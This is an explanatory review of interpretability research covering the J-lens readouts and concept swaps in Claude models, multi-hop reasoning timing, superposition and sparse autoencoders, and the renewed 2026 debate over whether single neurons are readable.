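Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt, each with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. The J-lens found the concept most reliably on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and larger on arithmetic, rhyming and multilingual prompts. The tuned lens came last. The J-lens beat the other two even when computed from an average over only ten passages.

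### Three regions of the model

The J-lens assigns each token in the vocabulary a vector at each layer, namely that token's row of the matrix W_U J. There are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so some combination of these vectors can produce practically any activation. To pick out something narrower, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with no negative amounts. The J-space part of an activation is the sum of this kind that comes closest to it. (Barez and colleagues use the name for the range of layers where the lens works best, which is a different thing.)

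In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, J-lens readouts were mostly noise through roughly the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they were words for concepts the model was working with, and the same word often stayed at the top across neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, they switched to the next token.

In one prompt, the experimenters told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens returned "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at successively higher middle layers. In the final layers it returned "edly", the next piece of the word.

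The researchers drew these boundaries from statistics of the lens's output, so the empty lower third could reflect a failure of the lens. To check, they ran one test that didn't depend on the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in gradually changing proportions and measured whether the resulting activation was closer to the first country's or the second's. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with the blend. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country's activation and then jumped to the other's. The model's processing does change at that depth. But the early layers still represented the blend, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether those layers hold concepts in a form that the lens can't detect.

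### Replacing a step

A word in a readout may be a by-product that the model never uses. To test for use, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in the middle of the computation. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in its middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation alone:

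h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Here the columns of V are the two vectors, and c holds the two amounts. σ swaps the amounts, so 5 and 0.2 would become 0.2 and 5. After the swap, the model answered "6".

On 50 two-hop questions, swapping the unstated concept made the matching new answer the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The concept swap took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answer directly. If it had worked only because the vector for "ant" happens to contain some of the vector for "6", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

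The researchers also tested how much of the model's representation of a concept affected its answers. For 90 questions, they averaged activations over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, which gave a vector for the concept without using the J-lens. They then split this vector into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping that part alone redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, or 6% when they also held the J-space contents at their original values.

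In a separate test, the experimenters swapped one country, month, animal or number word for another in prompts that asked for different facts about it. In the best-known case, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about capital, language and continent together. Success varied a good deal by category, from 42 of 48 trials for countries to none for number words. Across all four categories, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101.

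In all these tests, the swap covered every token position and usually a range of layers. The results are good evidence that the model uses the concept somewhere in that range, but they provide little evidence about which layer uses it.

The evidence was clearer for the arithmetic prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Opus 4.5 completes with 49. At the last position, 21 ranked first in the readout around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 in the final layers. The experimenters then altered the activation at one layer at a time by adding the average difference in activation between prompts with different intermediate values. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 did so around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only near the final layers.

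In the same problem, replacing 21 with 63 led Sonnet 4.5 towards 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7, while replacing 42 with 63 led it towards 70, which is 63 + 7. Since the same number produced different answers depending on which step it replaced, the model must have used it in the remaining steps. Swapping out the lens vectors that represent 4 or 17 had essentially no effect, so the model apparently computes 4 + 17 outside the J-space and then writes the result into it.

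### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position, across narrower and wider ranges of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the intervention wouldn't simply stop the model from outputting its answer. Accuracy on the two-hop questions fell from near perfect to near zero with the widest range. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the model's writing remained fluent.

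Fourteen longer tests gave mixed results. Scores for sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage hardly changed. Scores for analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Scores on grade-school word problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced results it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

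The losses don't closely track how much reasoning a task requires. TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test in which the model has to produce the answer itself, was among the tasks where performance fell, but the multiple-choice exam MMLU was not. Pruned models show a similar contrast between choosing an answer and generating one, so some of the losses may occur because any disturbance easily disrupts a generated answer. The swaps are better evidence about reasoning because they produce a specific wrong answer that the experimenters can predict.

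### What the J-lens misses, and what others have made of it

The J-lens has vectors only for concepts that are single tokens. "Prompt injection" appears as two words, and "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this by averaging the activations that come just before a longer word. With these vectors, they replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the composer of *Swan Lake*, and the model's answer changed from "Russian" to "German". But the vectors sometimes give the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

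A ranked list also leaves out how concepts relate. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't specify that the spider has eight legs. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. The J-space part also never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, so most of what goes on in the model lies outside it.

The paper's title compares the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can use. Like that workspace, the J-space has limited capacity and unusually strong connections to the rest of the network. However, feedback loops sustain the workspace in the brain, and a transformer has nothing equivalent within a single forward pass.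 Gurnee and colleagues call this the weakest part of the analogy and take no position on whether models have experiences.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, links to invited commentaries by experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory, gave feedback on earlier versions of the paper. The evidence for intermediate steps, such as the result of swapping "spider" for "ant", doesn't depend on the analogy with the brain.

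Tests on other models have shown smaller or less consistent benefits. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that the model Minerva-7B seemed to hold internally but suppress. In the middle band, the J-lens identified 25 such cases, including all 21 that the logit lens identified. In early layers, each lens identified cases that the other missed, as would happen with noise. The study concludes that the J-lens is more useful for reading activations than for intervening on them. This conclusion conflicts with the strong effects of swaps in Claude.

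The J-lens and the logit lens can also give very different readings of the same layer. In an example from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a model told to think of a sport without naming it wrote about a boot connecting with a sphere. At layer 42, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens returned punctuation at about 0.001. But in Huginn-0125, a model in the same study that runs its layers repeatedly, even the logit lens showed the right word weakly throughout.

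*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) extended the approach to models that process images. The models saw a national flag and answered a question about that country's capital, so they had to identify the country and then its capital. In 40 such cases, intervening on the country alone could redirect the final answer, and intervening on the capital as well gave better control.

### When each hop happens

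If a model answers a two-hop question in steps, the order of those steps should be detectable in its layers. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", such a model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. Researchers call John Lennon the bridge entity.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, scored how strongly the activation at the end of a description such as "the performer of Imagine" pointed to the first token of the bridge entity's name. To check whether the score reflected recall, they added a comma after the description, where a writer might give the name. In most middle and late layers, raising the score made the model more likely to give the name there. This supports using the score as a sign that the model has retrieved the entity, but it doesn't show where the information goes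 next.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, followed that path in six models. They started with 82,020 two-hop queries and discarded any that a model could still answer with the equivalent of "Imagine" or "performer" removed, since a shortcut would be enough for those. For each model, they then studied between 172 and 656 queries that it answered correctly. They read activations with Patchscopes, a method that can recover names that span several tokens. They took a prompt with short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung followed by an "x", inserted the activation in place of the "x", and let the model continue. If the model went on to describe John Lennon, they counted him as encoded in the activation.

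| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity readable at the end of the first hop | Answer readable at the last position | Failed queries that back-patching could repair (end of first hop / last position) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% of queries, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 39% / 47% |
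| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 57% / 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 63% / 62% |

The second and third columns give the average first layer at which the method succeeded. In every model the bridge entity became readable before the answer, although the gap was less than four layers out of 80 in Llama 3 70B. Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing from the first position to the last, for instance by blocking attention between them over seven layers at a time. At least one of their three methods detected this transfer in 78–97% of correctly answered queries, mostly in the middle layers.

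Some of their figures fit the two-step account less well. In three of the six models, the bridge entity became readable at the last position later, on average, than the answer did. The averages cover different sets of queries, so this doesn't contradict the proposed order, but it makes me doubt that "John Lennon" always has to reach the last position in readable form before the model can find "Yoko Ono".

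In most of these models, the bridge entity was readable within the first third of the layers, whereas J-lens readouts from the first third of Claude's layers were noise. The J-lens may miss concepts that are already there. Alternatively, because Patchscopes passes the inserted activation through further layers, those layers might finish identifying the performer. In that case, an early success would show that the activation contained enough information to work out "John Lennon", even if the original run had not yet done so.

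### Sending a late result back to an early layer

Models sometimes answer questions about two separate facts correctly but fail the question that combines them. Biran and colleagues suspected that the first hop finishes too late, when only the upper layers remain and these may not store the second fact. They tested this by back-patching, in which they recorded an activation at a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the activation at the same position in an earlier layer. Layers that the model had already passed could then process the partial result.

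Back-patching produced the right answer for between 32% and 66% of failed queries, depending on the model and position. This suggests that the information was often present but in the wrong place for the model to use it to reach the answer. But a query counted as repaired if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair to choose. It also gives the model both extra processing and access to earlier layers, so a success doesn't show which of the two the model lacked.

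If the explanation is right, the first hop should finish later in failed queries. It did in four of the six models, by between 0.2 layers (Llama 2 7B) and 3 layers (Llama 3 8B). In the other two it finished slightly earlier.

### Stages in a logic problem

Logic problems let researchers vary the order of the text while keeping the reasoning the same. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", to which the answer is "True". At each layer, they replaced the activations for one part of the prompt (the facts, the expression or the final query) with averages. The facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the query in late ones.

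The ranges were wide and overlapped, and Chen and colleagues base their claim on the order of the three stages rather than any cutoff. The order stayed the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, though they moved closer together. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B processed the facts and the expression at earlier layers than the Qwen3 models did.

The late position of the query is less informative than it looks, because the model produces its answer at the last token, which belongs to the query. Computation in the layers near the top can therefore affect the answer only through that position. The order of facts and expression is more interesting, but it shows only which part of the prompt the model depends on at a given depth, not which layer computes "¬A or ¬B".

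The analysis covers only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. Random guessing between "True" and "False" would get both right in a quarter of pairs. Llama and Mistral got both right in only 35–40%, so lucky guesses may make up a fair share of their examples. The Qwen3 models got both right in about 75% when the facts came first, which makes their results more reliable.

### Why a readable step need not happen where it is read

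Since the residual stream carries earlier results upward, a lens may show "Texas" at layer 50 even though layer 50 did not produce it. Even the first layer at which a word becomes readable may only have made it strong enough to reach the top of the list. The model also may not use the word right away. Chen and colleagues found that the positions holding the truth values still affected the answer in late layers, long after the model had first processed them, and that this late effect was stronger for logical rules on which the models made more mistakes.

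A word can also be readable at a layer without the model using it for the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the J-lens whatever the task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo over García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish, so it wasn't relying on the word for that task.

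The model broke lines of text at about the right width, which requires some record of how many characters it has written, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the experimenters asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The model can therefore carry out a step that doesn't appear in the J-lens, because the lens only shows results held in a form it can put into words.

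The depth of a step also depends on where it falls in the problem. "The spouse of John Lennon" can be the first hop in one question and the second in another. If Biran and colleagues are right, a model looks up this fact in lower layers when it is the first hop and in upper layers when it is the second, provided both sets of layers store it. The layer numbers in their table are averages over many facts, and none of them identifies a single layer where a model looks up spouses.

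The same word can serve different purposes at different layers. Gurnee and colleagues prompted Sonnet 4.5 with sentences that hinted at a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the vector for "France" in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. When they removed it between layers 38 and 54, the model could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. A lens would show "France" in both sets of layers, although the model relies on the earlier vector to avoid the word and the later one to say it.

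## Why were single neurons judged unreadable?

Lenses read the whole residual stream at once. To interpret a single neuron, a researcher can collect the texts that activate it most and infer its meaning from what they have in common. Several teams tried this between 2020 and 2023, and most of the field concluded from their results that neurons were the wrong place to look for meaning.

### A neuron for cats and cars

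The best-known neuron with several meanings is in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined this network and found many neurons that they could describe with confidence. They gave seven kinds of evidence for the neurons that detect curves. For example, when they rotated a curve, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also built a curve detector by setting weights by hand, and it behaved much like the trained one.

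Neuron 4e:55, by contrast, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these shared some subtle visual property, the researchers generated images that activated the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the researchers concluded that the neuron had several unrelated meanings. (Cammarata has since reinterpreted the neuron.) Such neurons make a network much harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

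Olah and colleagues also found a case where the mixing looked useful. A neuron in a middle layer detected cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer had no pure car neuron and instead spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing wasn't a failure to distinguish them. They suggested that this kind of mixing, which they called superposition, saves neurons. A later layer can still determine which one is present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

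After thousands of hours of study, they still believed that the typical neuron, or in some cases a combination of neurons, was understandable. Pessimism about reading single neurons came later, with work on language models.

### The evidence from language models

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the sentences that activate a neuron most can mislead researchers about what it responds to. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear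 pattern and drawn the wrong conclusion.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions in the activation space, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the high rate for random directions mainly by the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of texts occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that resemble one another, even if the direction has no meaning.

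The "neurons" in this study were the coordinates of the final layer's output, not the hidden units of an MLP. That output space has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to be more meaningful than random directions. The study is therefore weak evidence that MLP neurons are unreadable, but its advice to test an interpretation on several kinds of text still applies to them.

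Reading neurons by hand is also slow. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain them instead. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron based on texts and the neuron's activations on them. It then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the score measured how well the predictions matched. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

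A low score might mean that the neuron has no short description, or only that GPT-4 failed to find it. GPT-4 was responsible for some of the low scores, since scores rose when it revised its explanations against counterexamples, and human explanations were better still. Even high scores measured only when a neuron was active, not what it did. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might help the model predict a capital letter next or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about. Even these had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts they were supposed to represent.

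The most damaging result came from a human evaluation in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, scored neurons alongside features that the team had extracted by another method, without knowing which was which. The examples covered the whole range of activation, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their strongest activations. The rubric gave up to 14 points for confidence in an interpretation, its fit with the activations and the effects on the logits, and its specificity. The median neuron scored 0, which meant that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it, while the median extracted feature scored 12.

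One person judged the 162 neurons and features, all from a tiny model. With only 512 neurons for all of written language, that model may also pack more into each neuron than a large model does. But the gap between 0 and 12 was wide, and the study offered an explanation of why neurons are hard to read and a way around the problem.

### Five features in two dimensions

The explanation was superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The input x is a list of features, each of which is usually 0 and otherwise has a strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover it:

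h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature. If only feature i is active, at full strength, the recovered value of feature j is

x′(j) = ReLU(W(j)·W(i) + b(j))

For an inactive feature, this should be zero. It is zero if the two directions are perpendicular, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions.

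Suppose the network has to store five features in two dimensions. It can arrange them as a pentagon of five unit vectors 72° apart. Each vector overlaps with its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.309 and with the other two by cos 144° = −0.809. When feature 1 is active, its readout is 1, but features 2 and 5 also have readouts of 0.309. ReLU removes the negative readouts of features 3 and 4. Setting the bias b to −0.309 removes the false signals from features 2 and 5 as well, because a readout then has to exceed 0.309 to pass through the ReLU.

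| Features that are active | Readouts for features 1 to 5 before the threshold | After a threshold of 0.309 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 | 0.691, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.191, 0.618, 0.191, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.309, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first row, the threshold also subtracts 0.309 from the true signal. The network can compensate by lengthening its vectors. With a length of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.447, a feature at full strength comes out as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but weaker features still come out too low.

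In the third row, features 1 and 3 are active, but the network misses both and detects feature 2, which is absent. When all five are active, their vectors cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 2% of cases, compared with 81% if each is active half the time.

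Trained networks behaved consistently with this arithmetic. When features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important of the five, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. A version without ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because negative interference then distorts the output as much as positive interference does, and an extra feature always adds more error than it removes.

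The number of directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle store far more features than it has neurons, with much less overlap than in the two-dimensional pentagon.

If the two numbers in h were the activations of two neurons, and the first neuron's axis pointed along feature 1, that neuron would have a value of 1 for feature 1, 0.309 for features 2 and 5, and −0.809 for features 3 and 4. Someone who studied that neuron alone would find that it responds to several unrelated things, although the network can recover each feature from the two neurons together. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

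### Other reasons for several meanings

Superposition is one hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic. Even a model with fewer features than neurons might store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. For example, if a model stored two features in two neurons along directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons would respond to both features. The nonlinearity makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

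A neuron may also be ambiguous because ambiguity improves prediction. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four contexts, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each has a different next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts that case perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the others. Its average loss, which measures how poorly it predicts, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. The team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

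Or the neuron may have a single meaning that people don't recognise. OpenAI suggests that some neurons may represent concepts humans have no word for.

The right method depends on the cause. A rotation would separate features that are simply not aligned with the neurons. A better description would help with an unfamiliar concept. No method could separate the two meanings of the neuron for A and B, because its activation is the same for both. Only superposition requires a method that finds more directions than there are neurons.

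### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that tries to find those directions. It takes an activation vector x from the model and computes a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the vector from the list:

f = ReLU(W(e)(x − b(d)) + b(e))

x̂ = W(d) f + b(d)

The first line is the encoder, which decides which features are active and how strongly. The second is the decoder. Each column of W(d) is a feature's direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. The two b's are constant vectors. Training minimises

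loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features, or using them strongly. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The pentagon shows why this could work. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, about 90% of the nonzero activations involve only one feature and lie along one of five rays from the centre. An SAE with five dictionary items can rebuild these activations with the smallest sparsity penalty by pointing one item along each ray. This doesn't depend on what the features mean, so nobody has to label the data.

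Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their one-layer model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096. One of its features was for DNA sequences. DNA made up only a tiny part of what activated the most similar neuron, so nobody reading the neurons would have found it. A second model had a feature whose activations correlated with this one's at 0.92. Switching a feature off made the model worse at predicting the text that the feature should help with, and holding one at a high value made the model write matching text. These effects are good evidence because the SAE was trained only on the activations, not on what the model later did with them.

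*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported similar success around the same time. Other teams soon trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, the source of the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact, and replacing the model's activations with it makes the model perform worse. In the one-layer model, the dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warn that recovering the last few percent may need more and more features. The loss was greater in a large model. OpenAI reported in 2024 that passing GPT-4's activations through an SAE reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. An explanation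 in terms of SAE features omits whatever the reconstruction misses, and the missing part may be important for reasoning.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A dictionary of 512 features for the one-layer model had one for base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 features, there were three. One responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third, which puzzled the team at first, to strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 features, there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting and think of it as seeing the same territory at a finer resolution. In that case a small dictionary is a useful summary, but a claim that a model has a feature for base64 is partly about the dictionary size that the researcher chose.

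Feature absorption is harder to defend, and it results from the penalty on feature activations. Suppose a model has one direction for cities in Texas and another, perpendicular to it, for Dallas, and both are present at strength 1 whenever the text mentions Dallas. An SAE that uses a separate item for each direction incurs a penalty of 2λ. If it uses a single item that points midway between them, with an activation of √2, it rebuilds the same vector for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a Dallas item that includes the Texas direction, while the item for Texan cities stays at zero when the text mentions Dallas. The Texan cities item would still activate on Lubbock and El Paso, so its description would look right. But a researcher who used it to look for the "Texas" step in the question about Dallas would find nothing, even though the model did represent Texas.

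### Would random features do as well?

Any method that searches for patterns may find some in noise. Bricken and colleagues checked for this by shuffling their model's weights and training an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, and the team couldn't make sense of most of the others. They concluded that the trained model's features reflect more than the statistics of the text. Heap and colleagues (2025) got a less reassuring result with larger transformers, where automated scoring rated SAE features from random and trained models about equally interpretable. The two results may be compatible, since a feature that responds to one token is easy to describe and predict and can therefore get a high automated score without revealing anything the model has learned.

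Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, these handicapped SAEs did almost as well as normal ones:

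| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The handicapped versions still learned a good deal. In the third, a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to give it an overlap of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. So the experiment doesn't prove that trained SAEs find nothing real, but it does show, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, that the usual tests can't distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one.

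They also tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE was given the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the features that generated the data.

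### Practical tests and the defence

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on SAE features were worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team scaled back its research on SAEs. The same year, Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that includes steering a model towards a given concept. SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering.

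*Steering LLMs?* (2026) defends SAEs against these results, arguing that AxBench tested badly labelled features. A language model usually labels SAE features, and a researcher who relies on a wrong label will pick the wrong feature to steer with. When the study used labelled datasets to match features to concepts, SAEs steered much better than Wu and colleagues had reported, though they were still not fully competitive with prompting.

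These tasks also arguably favour probes and prompts, which require a researcher to know in advance which concept to look for. An SAE can find concepts that nobody thought of. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as tools for exploration, but the test on artificial data counts against it. The SAEs found mostly common features, and an investigator might most need to find a rare one, such as a feature for a kind of deception that a model seldom uses. A concept's absence from the dictionary is therefore little evidence that the model lacks it.

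In 2026, SAEs are still useful for suggesting what a model may represent, if someone then tests the suggestion by intervening on the model. Few SAE results support the stronger claim that the dictionary lists the model's true features. Anthropic has moved much of its work on circuits to transcoders, a related method, and researchers such as Arora and colleagues have gone back to studying neurons.

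The problems with SAEs weaken only part of the case against neurons. Jermyn's median score of 0 for neurons doesn't depend on SAEs, so it still holds, at least for that small model. But researchers also took the high scores of SAE features as a sign that these features were better units for explaining a model. If partly random features can score 0.87 for interpretability, a high score is not enough to show that.

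## Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word essay, that most single neurons are readable. Cammarata had helped to make the case against reading neurons individually. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and he started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 tried to explain the neurons of GPT-2. He now writes that much of the field, himself included, misread this evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. In November Goodfire published a technical companion paper, and two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellows programme, published a separate two-part study.

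Researchers had begun returning to neurons before Cammarata's essay. In January, Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so an explanation that uses neurons need not be longer than one that uses SAE features. Cammarata's essay made a stronger claim and reached a much wider audience.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells interpretability. Latent Space describes Goodfire's work in production at Rakuten, an online retailer. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes outside checks more valuable, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

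### Rereading the cat and the car

Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responded to a V shape that both have in common, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). If he is right, the neuron had a single meaning that nobody had recognised. A V-shape detector should also respond to an open shirt collar, and stop responding to a cat's face if someone edits out the V. However, the images that Olah's team generated to activate the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and a V shape doesn't obviously account for the fur or the shine.

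The original example of superposition came from the same network. In it, a car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The team thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a serious problem for the example, since storing a feature this way is useful only if something later recovers it. It was also the only circuit of its kind that the team published, and Cammarata knows of none from anyone else.

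He proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to respond to something related to what it already detects, and then to something more distantly related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and then to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron might find that it responds to "Riyadh" and to a phrase about home repairs, and conclude that it has two unrelated meanings.

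The two explanations make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Superposition allows almost arbitrary groupings as long as the things rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalization each new meaning grows out of an earlier one. But a determined person can find some chain of associations between almost any two topics, so a record of how a neuron developed during training is much better evidence than an interpretation of the finished neuron. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, followed the least readable neurons he could find, and reports that they took on new meanings reasonably close to their earlier ones.

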